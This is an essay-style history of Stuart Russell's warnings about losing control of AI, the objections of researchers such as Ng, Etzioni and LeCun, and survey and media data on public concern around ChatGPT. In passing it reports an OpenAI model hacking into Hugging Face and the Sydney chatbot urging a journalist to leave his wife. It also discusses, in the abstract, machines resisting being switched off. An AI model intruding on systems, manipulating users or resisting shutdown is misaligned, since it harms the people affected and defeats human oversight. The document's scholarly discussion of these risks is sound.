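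Russell gave the letter much of the credit. He told Time that recent advances and expressions of concern by leading scientists, such as the letter, had "made governments receptive", and that "humanity returned to the office" at the end of March. His own diary suggests that parts of the British, American and French governments were already paying attention by February. The letter did not start their interest, but it may well have brought in more senior people or made them more willing to act.

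On 25 July 2023, Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Bengio and Amodei. His opening statement returned to the alien message of 2014, which had become an email by the time of *Human Compatible*. He said that humanity had answered with an out-of-office reply and had now, fortunately, read the email. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called the email "a siren blaring for everyone to hear". Blumenthal also retold the story about Rutherford and moonshine that Russell had used on Edge nine years before. He had already said that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", and that the picture of an AI out of control held their attention.

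The senators soon turned from loss of control to other subjects. Blumenthal first asked the witnesses about threats to the 2024 election. Russell answered at length, and his suggestions included keeping an encrypted store of everything a model writes so that platforms could check suspicious text against it. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said his priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and used his questions to press Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic.

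The core of Russell's message had hardly changed by the time he spoke in the Senate. Slides from his 2019 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, already contain Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine, along with the King Midas and coffee examples. They value human-level AI at about $13,500 trillion, and his figure in the Senate was at least $14,000 trillion.

Russell's demands had changed a great deal by 2023. In 2013 he wanted researchers to think hard, in 2014 he wanted more research, and by 2023 he wanted laws. He told the senators that people should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, and that no algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being. He also wanted a kill switch to be triggered if a system copies itself or breaks into other computers, and regulators to force developers to withdraw systems that break the rules. Taylor (2023)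 reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* that, at a technology festival in London that September, he added a fine of 10% of the developer's annual revenue and said that even sandwiches are more heavily regulated than AI. The change in his demands weakens him as a test case, because a senator could act on them but could have done very little with the 2014 article. However, the demands had probably changed for the same reason as the reception. His centre wrote in 2023 that it had discussed policy "as a hypothetical for many years" and that it was now becoming a reality.

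ChatGPT and its rivals also gave him better examples. In his written testimony, he described how "Sydney", a chatbot built into Microsoft's search engine, declared its love for a New York Times journalist and kept urging him to leave his wife. He also described an experiment with students at MIT in which chatbots, within an hour, suggested four possible pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA.

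Sydney fitted a new version of Russell's argument. Until then he had mostly described machines whose designers gave them the wrong objective. Nobody gives a large language model an objective such as persuading a man to leave his wife, but it may pick up such goals by learning to imitate people who write to persuade, sell or seduce. Russell argued that nobody can then find out which goals it has. He had no direct evidence that Sydney had a goal in this sense, and he admitted that much of what anyone knew about how such systems work was anecdotal. Still, audiences found it easier to take seriously a real chatbot that millions of people had read about than an imaginary robot in a coffee shop.

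Journalists were still writing about Russell in 2026. Air Mail's article that August offered two further reasons why people had been slow to listen. Hollywood may have taught them to treat runaway machines as science fiction, or they may have been unable to take in one more impending doom. That July, Gardels had based a column in the magazine Noema, *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, on an interview with Russell. The headline is bolder than some of Russell's remarks. He distinguished the moment when people lose control from an earlier one, when too little time remains to solve the problem first, and said that most of the people he talks to think the earlier moment has passed. He also repeated a chief executive's prediction that governments would not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell and his co-authors had used a Johnny Depp film to introduce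 the subject in 2014, but Gardels could open with an incident from that same month, in which an OpenAI model had hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

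## Why did other AI researchers not take up the warning?

Before 2023, a reporter who had read Russell or Bostrom and wanted a second opinion would probably have called an AI researcher, who would often have said there was no urgent problem. Some of the reasons researchers gave were good given the evidence at the time, but others were weak even then, and Russell answered several of those in print.

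### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, gave the best-remembered reason in February 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared evil AI to overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people may one day colonise and overcrowd the planet, but nobody can do anything useful about that now. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, if it ever did.

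Ng supported his joke with an argument about translation systems. They had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that almost all the value of deep learning came from systems that learn from labelled examples, so the supply of labelled data limited them. Systems that learn from unlabelled data might do better, but they needed a breakthrough, and nobody could predict when it would come.

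Ng described the AI of 2015 accurately, and he was right to point to learning from unlabelled data, which is mostly how the language models behind ChatGPT later learned. But nobody can say that a breakthrough is centuries away if its date can't be predicted. When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, Ng talked about algorithms instead of answering, as the interviewer noticed.

Another researcher, Murray Shanahan, put the objection to Ng that December, at a symposium Shanahan helped organise during NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. By then Ng was comparing the worry to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri rather than Mars. He argued that even the best forecasters can't see five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Shanahan replied that someone who knows nothing about the world beyond five years can't rule out human-level AI in 20. *Highlights and impressions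 from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) records the exchange. Krakovna also reported that Ng thought somebody should be doing long-term safety research, which his line about Mars doesn't suggest, though it wasn't his cup of tea. He took the same position at a conference in March 2016, saying he had no objection to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it" (Fortune, 2016).

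In September 2016, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had designed after the Asilomar panel, published a more official version of the argument that the danger was far off. For its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a panel of 17, mostly AI researchers, considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They pointed out that each existing system was built for a single task after years of specialised work, and that nobody had made a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to do so soon.

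All of that was reasonable for the 15 years that "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030" was meant to cover. But the report also said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible", and a study of city life up to 2030 could not establish what is possible.

The panel's leaders, Grosz and Stone (2018), later wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the panel had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic. They still regarded general-purpose AI as science fiction, arguing that driving a car and folding laundry need different algorithms and that people wrongly assume a machine with one skill can acquire the other. The panel wanted to sound balanced, but because it had discounted the warnings at the start, its report could hardly serve as an independent check on them.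 The report nevertheless reached a wide public through The New York Times, the BBC, and American and Canadian public radio.

Russell's reply was milder than readers of the coverage might have expected. When MIT Technology Review asked him about the study for an article that survives as gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, he wrote that he agreed the threat was not imminent but rejected the implication that there was no long-term risk. Tegmark objected to the remark about superhuman robots, which he said some AI researchers found too pessimistic. Both sides would therefore have said that AI would not escape human control within the decade. They disagreed about whether a danger several decades away deserved attention now, which is harder to convey in a headline.

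### What researchers said in confidence

Surveys suggest that many researchers were less sure of a good outcome than the line about Mars implies. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 answered in May and June 2016. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Respondents also divided 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5%.

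Later surveys produced similar dates, and the 2022 survey produced the same 5%. The 2019 survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a slightly different question about the worst outcome, and Grace (2022) gives the median answer as 2%.

| Survey taken | Even chance of human-level AI by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 | 2060 | 2% |
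| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |

The 2022 results came out in August, before ChatGPT. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 37 since 2016, but six years had passed in the meantime, so the expected date moved only from 2061 to 2059. The typical researcher was no more worried than before. But when Grace (2023) compared individual answers, the most notable change since 2016 was a larger group of people who thought an extremely bad outcome very likely.

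The 5% is not a measurement of the risk, because people who must spread 100% over five outcomes will often put a little on each, and small changes in wording changed other answers enormously. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that one group of researchers put the chance of machines outdoing people at every task within 20 years at 10%. Another group, asked first about particular jobs and then about all of them, put the chance that machines could do every job by then at 0.01%, even though jobs are made of tasks. Four out of five of the researchers invited did not respond, although those who did had similar seniority and citation counts to those who didn't.

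Still, many respondents evidently believed that the problem was real but that somebody else should deal with it, which was more or less what Ng had said. In 2016, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and only 12% wanted less. Two thirds called the problem Russell had described at least moderately important, but only a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field.

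### One survey, two headlines

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and sat on the Stanford panel, tried to settle the matter with data, challenging a survey that Bostrom had cited in his book. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years of human-level AI. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, criticised the sample because only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and because people who specialise in building general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early.

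In March 2016 AAAI asked 193 of its fellows, on Etzioni's behalf, when "we" would achieve superintelligence. The one-question survey quoted Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows replied, including Hinton and Norvig. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

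Etzioni added the last two groups together and took this to mean that 92.5% of the field's most distinguished people did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future. That September, he concluded in MIT Technology Review that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied with Russell in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They added up the other three groups and suggested that the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted the AI researcher best known for worrying about the risk as evidence that experts were not worried. Dafoe and Russell also noted that Etzioni had never asked about danger. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which did ask, more than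 half of the most-cited researchers who responded saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad.

Etzioni's conclusion followed from his data only if a danger more than 25 years away is not a danger. Dafoe and Russell rightly pointed out that the same reasoning would dismiss climate change, and Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. The figure Dafoe and Russell favoured is also open to some doubt. "More than half" of the most-cited respondents means about 15 people, if Walsh's count is correct, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes much milder than extinction.

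The argument ended on 2 November, when Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that time would tell about the rest, and did not defend the missing premise. His survey remains decent evidence that senior researchers did not expect superintelligence soon. A minister who read it in 2016 could reasonably have dealt with other problems first, but it gave no reason to think that this one would never need attention.

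### The missing survival instinct

Another objection concerned autonomy rather than timing. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Etzioni's complaint from December 2014 that the popular dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy". A system can be very good at answering questions without deciding for itself what to do next. This was true of the products researchers were building, which suggested that they could stay safe by continuing to build products of that kind. But that depended on nobody wanting machines that act on their own, and companies were already working on driverless cars.

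Ng also saw no path from current software to sentience or to a machine that turns evil. At the NIPS symposium in December 2015, LeCun said he expected advanced AI to be unlike people and warned against treating it as if it were human. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed this point in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a Scientific American article published in September 2019. They argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that AI has no reason to share them because it did not evolve.

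This objection was weak even in 2015, because the argument about the off switch had never relied on an instinct. Russell made this point to LeCun on Facebook soon after the article appeared, again using the example of his coffee-fetching robot.

LeCun answered that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such a bare objective without building in safeguards. This is a better objection than the one about instincts. The disagreement then became whether engineers would foresee every safeguard they needed, and neither man could prove his answer with the systems of 2019.

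### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun before 2022

LeCun was the steadiest of the three pioneers, though he took the future of AI seriously as a subject. In January 2016 he organised a symposium on it at New York University, where Tegmark (2016), in *The Future of AI*, noticed that speaker after speaker was optimistic. At NIPS a month earlier, LeCun had compared progress towards general AI to travelling through mountains in fog, able to see some of the peaks ahead but not how many more lie behind them. The comparison conveys uncertainty well, but it doesn't support confidence that general AI is far off.

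Hinton was not quoted in the coverage of the 2015 letter, but he was already pessimistic about AI. Raffi Khatchadourian, who had met him at a scientific meeting in London, reported his views in a November 2015 New Yorker article on Bostrom. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but he thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such a machine, he said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton therefore accepted a good part of Russell's argument eight years before he became famous for it, but he believed there was plenty of time.

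The evidence of Bengio's views in these years is mostly second-hand. David Krueger, who joined the field during the deep-learning boom and worked on AI safety, remembers Bengio moving fairly quickly from dismissing the concern to calling it valid. Krueger says that by about 2016 Bengio thought it was good for a few people to study the problem, but that other problems were more pressing. He also recalls that all three men played down the risk when journalists asked about it. Hinton's remarks in The New Yorker are an exception, though they were a few lines in a very long article about somebody else.

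In 2016, none of the three was giving the warnings that Hinton and Bengio would give in 2023, so a reporter could not have got these leaders of the new field to confirm Russell's fears.

### Russell's standing and the mood of the field

Researchers could fairly say that Hawking and Musk did not know the technology, and Ng distinguished them from "those of us shipping AI technology". Researchers could also dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher, though that did not answer his argument. Neither objection applied to Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

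Krueger recalls that deep-learning researchers around him had another reason for dismissing Russell. They considered him "GOFAI", short for good old-fashioned AI, the tradition of hand-written rules and logic that came before modern machine learning. Deep learning had just beaten older methods at recognising images, and people who had backed those methods seemed to have lost a long dispute. But an association with older methods was a poor reason to doubt Russell, because his argument is about what happens when a machine pursues a badly chosen objective, regardless of how the machine gained its abilities.

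Krueger was writing from memory in 2026, thinks Russell was right, and claims only to describe his own part of the field. Other evidence only partly fits his account. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of scientists who took the danger seriously, includes McAllester, who worked on automated reasoning and planning as well as machine learning. That could have encouraged the idea that worry was for the older generation. But Shane Legg of DeepMind belonged to the new one, and at NIPS in 2015 he called AI safety both overblown and underemphasised. He meant that the danger was less imminent than the media implied, but that the research problems were challenging and deserved more thought and resources. The 2016 survey also went to the kind of researcher Krueger describes, and two thirds of respondents rated Russell's problem at least moderately important. Snobbery about Russell may have kept some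 of them from reading him, but it can't explain why those who accepted the problem still didn't want to work on it.

Krueger's other explanation, that researchers did not want to spoil their enjoyment of success by admitting it might be dangerous, is more persuasive. Deep learning had been the underdog for decades, and its researchers were having their first great successes. Attendance at NIPS almost doubled in 2015, to nearly 4,000, and Krakovna came away with a visceral sense of how fast the field was moving. Hinton was unusually frank about the appeal of the research. When Bostrom asked him why he continued with work that he expected governments to abuse, he replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

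Researchers also worried that public fear could harm their field. The Stanford panel warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI down or drive it underground, and that badly informed regulation would be "a tragic mistake". These concerns were legitimate, but they gave researchers a reason to sound reassuring. Some of the doubters also had a financial reason, since Ng worked for Baidu and LeCun for Facebook. But concern about safety could raise money too. OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a promise to keep AI beneficial and about $1 billion in pledges. Ng also kept telling audiences that AI would destroy jobs, which a company selling AI would probably not want people to hear.

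By 2016 open mockery had become rarer. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a widely read technical paper, came out that year, and a top machine-learning conference hosted a workshop on the subject for the first time. Krueger describes strangers at conferences responding with a new respect. When he told them he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that was cool and explain that they worked on computer vision.

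### The harms already happening

Some researchers thought that talk of losing control of AI was itself harmful because it drew attention away from problems that people already had. In a talk at Stanford in January 2017, Ng argued that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash the much more serious problem of job losses, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI, raised concerns about bias and surveillance in a New York Times article headlined "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She described software that mislabelled photographs of black people, and risk scores and predictive policing that could turn past discrimination into future arrests. She observed that the people speaking most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men, who might well see a machine smarter than themselves as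 the greatest threat, while people who already faced discrimination had more immediate threats to worry about.

Crawford had a strong case for giving priority to the harms she described. They already had victims, and regulators could act on them at once, whereas in 2016 nobody could point to a machine that had resisted being switched off. But the warning could distract people from those harms and still be correct, and the backgrounds of the people who made it don't settle whether it was.

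It is harder to establish whether the warnings took anything away from other causes. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, traced the tension back several years before the pause letter. They found that researchers who had struggled to get funding or a hearing for their work on algorithmic harm resented the money going to existential risk, while others denied that there was an imbalance. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assessed the complaint as it appeared after ChatGPT. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rush of investment in AI, and saw no reason why extra money could not support work on both kinds of harm.

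The complaint that warnings about loss of control crowded out other issues is also harder to support for the years before 2023. Policy had barely responded to the warnings, so they can't have pushed much else off governments' agendas. They may have affected other researchers more, by drawing away grants, newspaper space and good students, since $10 million from Musk was a large sum in that competition.

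Both groups distrusted companies' assessments of their own systems and wanted outside scrutiny. According to Bristow and colleagues, they also supported many of the same policy proposals. In public, though, each tended to say that the other was focusing on the wrong problem. A reporter who suspected Ng of defending his industry and called one of the industry's critics instead could easily have heard the same advice not to dwell on AI escaping human control.

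## Did coverage and public concern rise with ChatGPT or with the new warnings?

ChatGPT was released sixteen weeks before the pause letter of 22 March 2023, so the new warnings cannot explain any rise in coverage or concern during that time. Coverage of AI rose steeply in those weeks. Americans were also more worried about extinction from AI in January 2023 than in 2015, but pollsters had not asked them in between, so part of the increase may predate ChatGPT. In the American polls that began just after the letter, concern did not rise during the rest of 2023.

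### Before ChatGPT

Eric Horvitz, who convened the Asilomar panel of 2009, later helped measure how often the press reported the fear that the panel had played down. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) went through the more than three million articles The New York Times published between January 1986 and mid-2016. They picked out some 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one and mark the hopes and fears it expressed.

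The share of AI articles that mentioned the fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. AI articles also became much more common from late 2009, so the number of mentions grew even faster, but it remained tiny. Fast and Horvitz found 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year in a newspaper that published about 100,000 articles a year. They counted leniently, including a paragraph even if only one of the three workers voted for it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs did not express it. At the same error rate, about 45 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes.

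Not every mention was a warning. One of Fast and Horvitz's examples comes from the newspaper's story about Asilomar, where most of the scientists had discounted the danger, and another is about Musk and Hawking. Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. Fast and Horvitz also ran a classifier over comments on the large online forum Reddit and found that talk of losing control grew there too between 2010 and 2015. The fear was therefore spreading beyond one newspaper, though Reddit's users don't represent the general public.

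The Conversation published a simpler count by a scholar of the apocalypse in the ancient world and a scholar of the modern press. They searched The Washington Post, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal from 1980 to 2023 for articles containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". After removing those about religion and entertainment, they found 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was practically absent until 2015. However fast the fear of losing control of AI was growing, journalists at these newspapers still wrote about the apocalypse mainly in connection with other threats.

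In the English-language press as a whole, the increase came a little later but well before ChatGPT. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the newspaper database Nexis for articles containing both "existential risk" and AI. She found more than 2,000 since 2005, with a clear upturn from about 2017, which she attributed to advances in deep learning and growing concern about the ethics of algorithms. About 200 of these appeared in British newspapers, the first in 2007. That is roughly one a month, and the average before 2023 must have been lower, because the total includes the burst of articles that spring.

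Her search counts only stories that contain "existential risk", a specialists' phrase, so it would miss a story in which Hawking predicts the end of the human race without using the term. Some of the upturn may therefore reflect journalists picking up the phrase. The search is more useful as a record of whom journalists quoted. Bostrom appeared from the start. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, dominated for some years after 2012, and Musk joined them in 2015. Hinton became a leading voice only in May 2023, when he left Google. Rees told The Sunday Telegraph as late as September 2022 that people were more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from artificial intelligence.

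AI had not been one of Britons' main fears either. Since 2016 the polling company YouGov (2023) has asked them to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In 2016, 5% picked robots or AI, and in February 2022, two months after the BBC broadcast Russell's Reith Lectures, 7% did. In January 2022, YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 people whether technology or the environment was more likely to cause an extinction, and 27% chose technology while 51% chose the environment.

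Yet support for precautions had grown a great deal. In 2016, 27% of Britons thought the government should have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, and by early 2022 the figure was 44%. YouGov called this the biggest single change since 2016, larger than those for climate change or nuclear war. Many people evidently wanted a plan for this danger even though very few ranked it among the likeliest. The 17-point increase came before ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, so neither caused it.

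The American polling record starts in 2015, when Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April. It asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28% somewhat worried, a total of 44%. That total was 54% among people with no more than a high-school education and 28% among college graduates.

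By then Hawking's BBC interview was four months old and the 2015 letter eleven weeks old. The 44% includes any effect those warnings had, but nobody can say how large it was without an earlier poll. Monmouth's press release quoted Richard Scherl, a computer scientist at the university, who reassured readers that there was "still a huge gap" between machines and human-level intelligence.

### Between ChatGPT and the pause letter

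The best count of coverage around ChatGPT's release is in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). It covers articles from the six months before and after the release on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842. The abstract gives the increase as tenfold, but 842 is 6.4 times 132, and the main text also gives a little over six.

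The increase began around the end of November 2022, when Google searches for AI also surged. The pause letter came nearly four months later, so ChatGPT is by far the most likely cause. At nearly every site, at least half of the later articles mention ChatGPT.

The date of the increase is more certain than its exact size. Ryazanov and colleagues collected the articles through Google after the year was over, and Google may favour recent pages. This may partly explain why only about 1% of the Fox News articles in their collection date from before ChatGPT. They judged that this bias did not seriously distort the results. Even if it doubled the apparent growth, coverage would still have tripled.

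Evidence from Sweden is smaller in scale but better dated. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion articles about AI published between 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI, of which 74 were mainly about it. Three academics read those 74 and classified each by whether its main argument concerned a concrete near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk. The number of articles jumped from January 2023, two months before the pause letter. Articles about near-term risks accounted for most of the increase, while those about hypothetical or existential risks increased less.

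One of the long-term warnings appeared in Göteborgs-Posten on 18 February 2023. Its author accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and argued that ChatGPT was only a small step from machines with human-level abilities. Six days later the same newspaper printed an article whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". One of its authors also worked on the study, and her colleagues coded that article. People were therefore already arguing about existential risk in Swedish newspapers before the new letters, and they were using ChatGPT as evidence.

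The Swedish articles do not fit the simplest explanation based on who gave the warnings. Academics alone wrote 8 of the 11 articles about long-term risk, but none of those academics was a computer scientist. They came mainly from mathematics, economics, philosophy and neuroscience, and one mathematician wrote four of the articles. Politicians wrote none. In this case the warning grew without the people who built AI, though with so few articles, one prolific professor can change the pattern.

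Nearly all the evidence on public opinion in these sixteen weeks comes from one poll. Monmouth University repeated its 2015 question with 805 adults between 26 and 30 January 2023. ChatGPT was eight weeks old, and 60% of respondents had heard of products like it. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4. The poll found that 55% were worried about AI as a threat to human existence, up 11 points from 2015. The share who were very worried had risen from 16% to 25%, and the share who were not at all worried had fallen from 27% to 16%.

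Eleven points is more than chance would easily produce, though by less than the published margins suggest. Monmouth gives a margin of error of 5.7 points for 2023 and 3.1 points for 2015. To get the margin on the difference, one squares both, adds them and takes the square root:

√(5.7² + 3.1²) ≈ 6.5 points

But the two margins are not alike. The 2023 figure allows for the weighting that makes a sample match the population, and weighting makes results less precise. A simple random sample of 805 people would have a margin of only about 3.5 points, so the allowance multiplied it by about 1.65. The 2015 figure contains no such allowance. If weighting had the same effect that year, the true margin was about 5.1 points, and the margin on the difference becomes:

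√(5.7² + 5.1²) ≈ 7.6 points

The rise still exceeds it. Worry about extinction probably increased by somewhere between 3 and 19 points, a wide range that excludes zero.

Other opinions about AI had hardly changed. The share of Americans who thought it would do more harm than good went from 42% in 2015 to 41% in 2023. The share who expected it to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%, and the share who expected it to hurt the quality of life went from 54% to 56%. But Americans had come to take one particular danger more seriously. This could have happened because machines had begun to look more powerful, or because eight years of warnings about that danger had gradually persuaded them.

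Monmouth published no reading between its two polls, which were nearly eight years apart, so they cannot show when worry rose from 44% to 55%. If the 11-point rise was spread evenly, it came to about 1.4 points a year, and the eight weeks after ChatGPT's release would account for about 0.2 of a point. Worry could also have stayed at 44% until November 2022 and then jumped. Long-run, comparable polls on AI are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* The rise came before both the pause letter and the extinction statement, so neither could have caused it.

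Another result makes it harder to attribute the rise in concern to ChatGPT. In a Monmouth poll, people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried as those who had heard a little or nothing. If news of ChatGPT had made people worry, those who had heard more should have been more worried.

In 2015, worry was 44% among people who had heard a lot, 42% among those who had heard a little and 47% among those who had heard nothing. By 2023, the share who had heard a lot had risen from 12% to 35%. Applying the 2015 levels of worry to the 2023 groups gives a total of 43%, slightly less than in 2015, so people moving from one group to another cannot account for the rise in worry. Worry must have grown within the groups, apparently among people who had heard a little as well as those who had heard a lot.

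That fits a slow change since 2015 better than a sudden scare, but the groups are too small to settle the matter. Only about 105 people in the 2023 poll had heard nothing, so the margin of error for them is about 16 points after weighting, and the poll could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. People can also come to sense that machines have become powerful without feeling that they have heard much about "recent developments". Comparing the 60% who had heard of products like ChatGPT with the 40% who hadn't would be more relevant.

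### After the pause letter

Journalists wrote about AI in more alarming terms in the six months after ChatGPT's release than in the six months before. Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. It nearly always applies the label "Warning" because of some form of the verb "to warn". On the sites they studied, this label occurred 37 times in sentences about AI before the release and 845 times afterwards, about a 23-fold increase. They also had far more sentences from the second period, so the label's share of all labels only tripled.

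Most of the growth in articles mentioning danger came from the growth in articles about AI. Before ChatGPT, 37.7% of the articles contained at least one sentence about risk, weapons, crime or a similar danger, and afterwards 44.8% did. Multiplying these shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 such articles a month before ChatGPT and nearly 380 after. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 320 a month.

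Most of the dangers were different from the one Russell had described. Two coders read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. The share in which AI was the source of the danger, rather than a remedy or a neutral presence, rose from about a third to about two thirds. Much of this increase came from fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. Another part came from vague references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" that specified no harm, and the share of these roughly doubled, to nearly 30%. The number of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, rose from 15 to 100 but stayed at about 1.9% of the total. This is only a rough guide, because a writer can discuss loss of control without using that term. Still, readers saw more about advanced AI mainly because coverage of all kinds of AI had grown.

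These figures cannot show how much of the alarm was due to the new warnings. The second period runs to 31 May 2023, so its last ten weeks follow the pause letter and include Hinton's departure from Google and the first two days of the extinction statement. Articles about these events would use the word "warn" often, so the tripling may have occurred mostly in the spring. The list of Russell's press appearances kept by his own centre fits that guess, since it rises modestly after ChatGPT and far more after the letter. Experts, executives and politicians also took up a larger share of the later coverage, but that comparison also treats the six months as a single period. The apocalypse count in The Conversation, where AI overtook nuclear war for the first time in 2023, has the same limitation because it is annual.

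YouGov's British poll shows the sharpest increase in concern but gives the least evidence of what caused it. In mid-2023, 17% of Britons named robots or AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, up from 7% fifteen months earlier. With samples of the usual size, that rise is far too large to be chance. But ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation all came between the two polls, and YouGov published the 2023 result about a week after the extinction statement.

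Answers to this question can change within weeks. YouGov reported that the share who named nuclear war rose from 43% in January 2022 to 61% within weeks, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The 10-point rise for AI could likewise have happened in a single month, either December 2022 or May 2023. The British figures do make a steady rise less likely, because the share naming AI grew by 2 points in nearly six years and then by 10 in fifteen months. Support for contingency plans also rose faster, from 44% to 64%, though it had been climbing for years.

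Even then, Britons did not become more afraid of extinction itself. Between 9% and 11% expected it in their lifetimes, much as before, so some people had changed their minds only about the cause. Nuclear war, at 55%, was still named far more often than AI. In another YouGov survey from the same period, only 17% said their first thoughts about AI were apocalyptic, while 52% thought first of everyday effects, such as changes to jobs.

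The American question from YouGov is more direct, but the company seems to have started asking it too late to measure ChatGPT's effect. The first result, in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), is from 3 April, twelve days after the pause letter. Of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. An earlier question in the poll mentioned the letter and its reference to "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more concerned.

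YouGov checked this within days, in a second poll between 7 and 11 April. This time it asked about the pause after the extinction question, listed eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not end humanity, as 10% did. The result was again 46%. AI came fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), a pandemic and climate change. YouGov also varied its description of the pause. Support was 57% when the question didn't mention anyone who wanted a pause, and 61% when it cited more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears. Only about 330 people were given each version, so the four-point difference may well be chance.

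The later readings all use the wording about the end of the human race.

| When YouGov asked Americans | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

These YouGov figures show no lasting rise in fear among Americans after the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, the most authoritative warning so far. The November figure, from six months after the statement, was three points lower than the one from April, a fall that could just about be chance. Fear might have risen briefly in June and faded by November.

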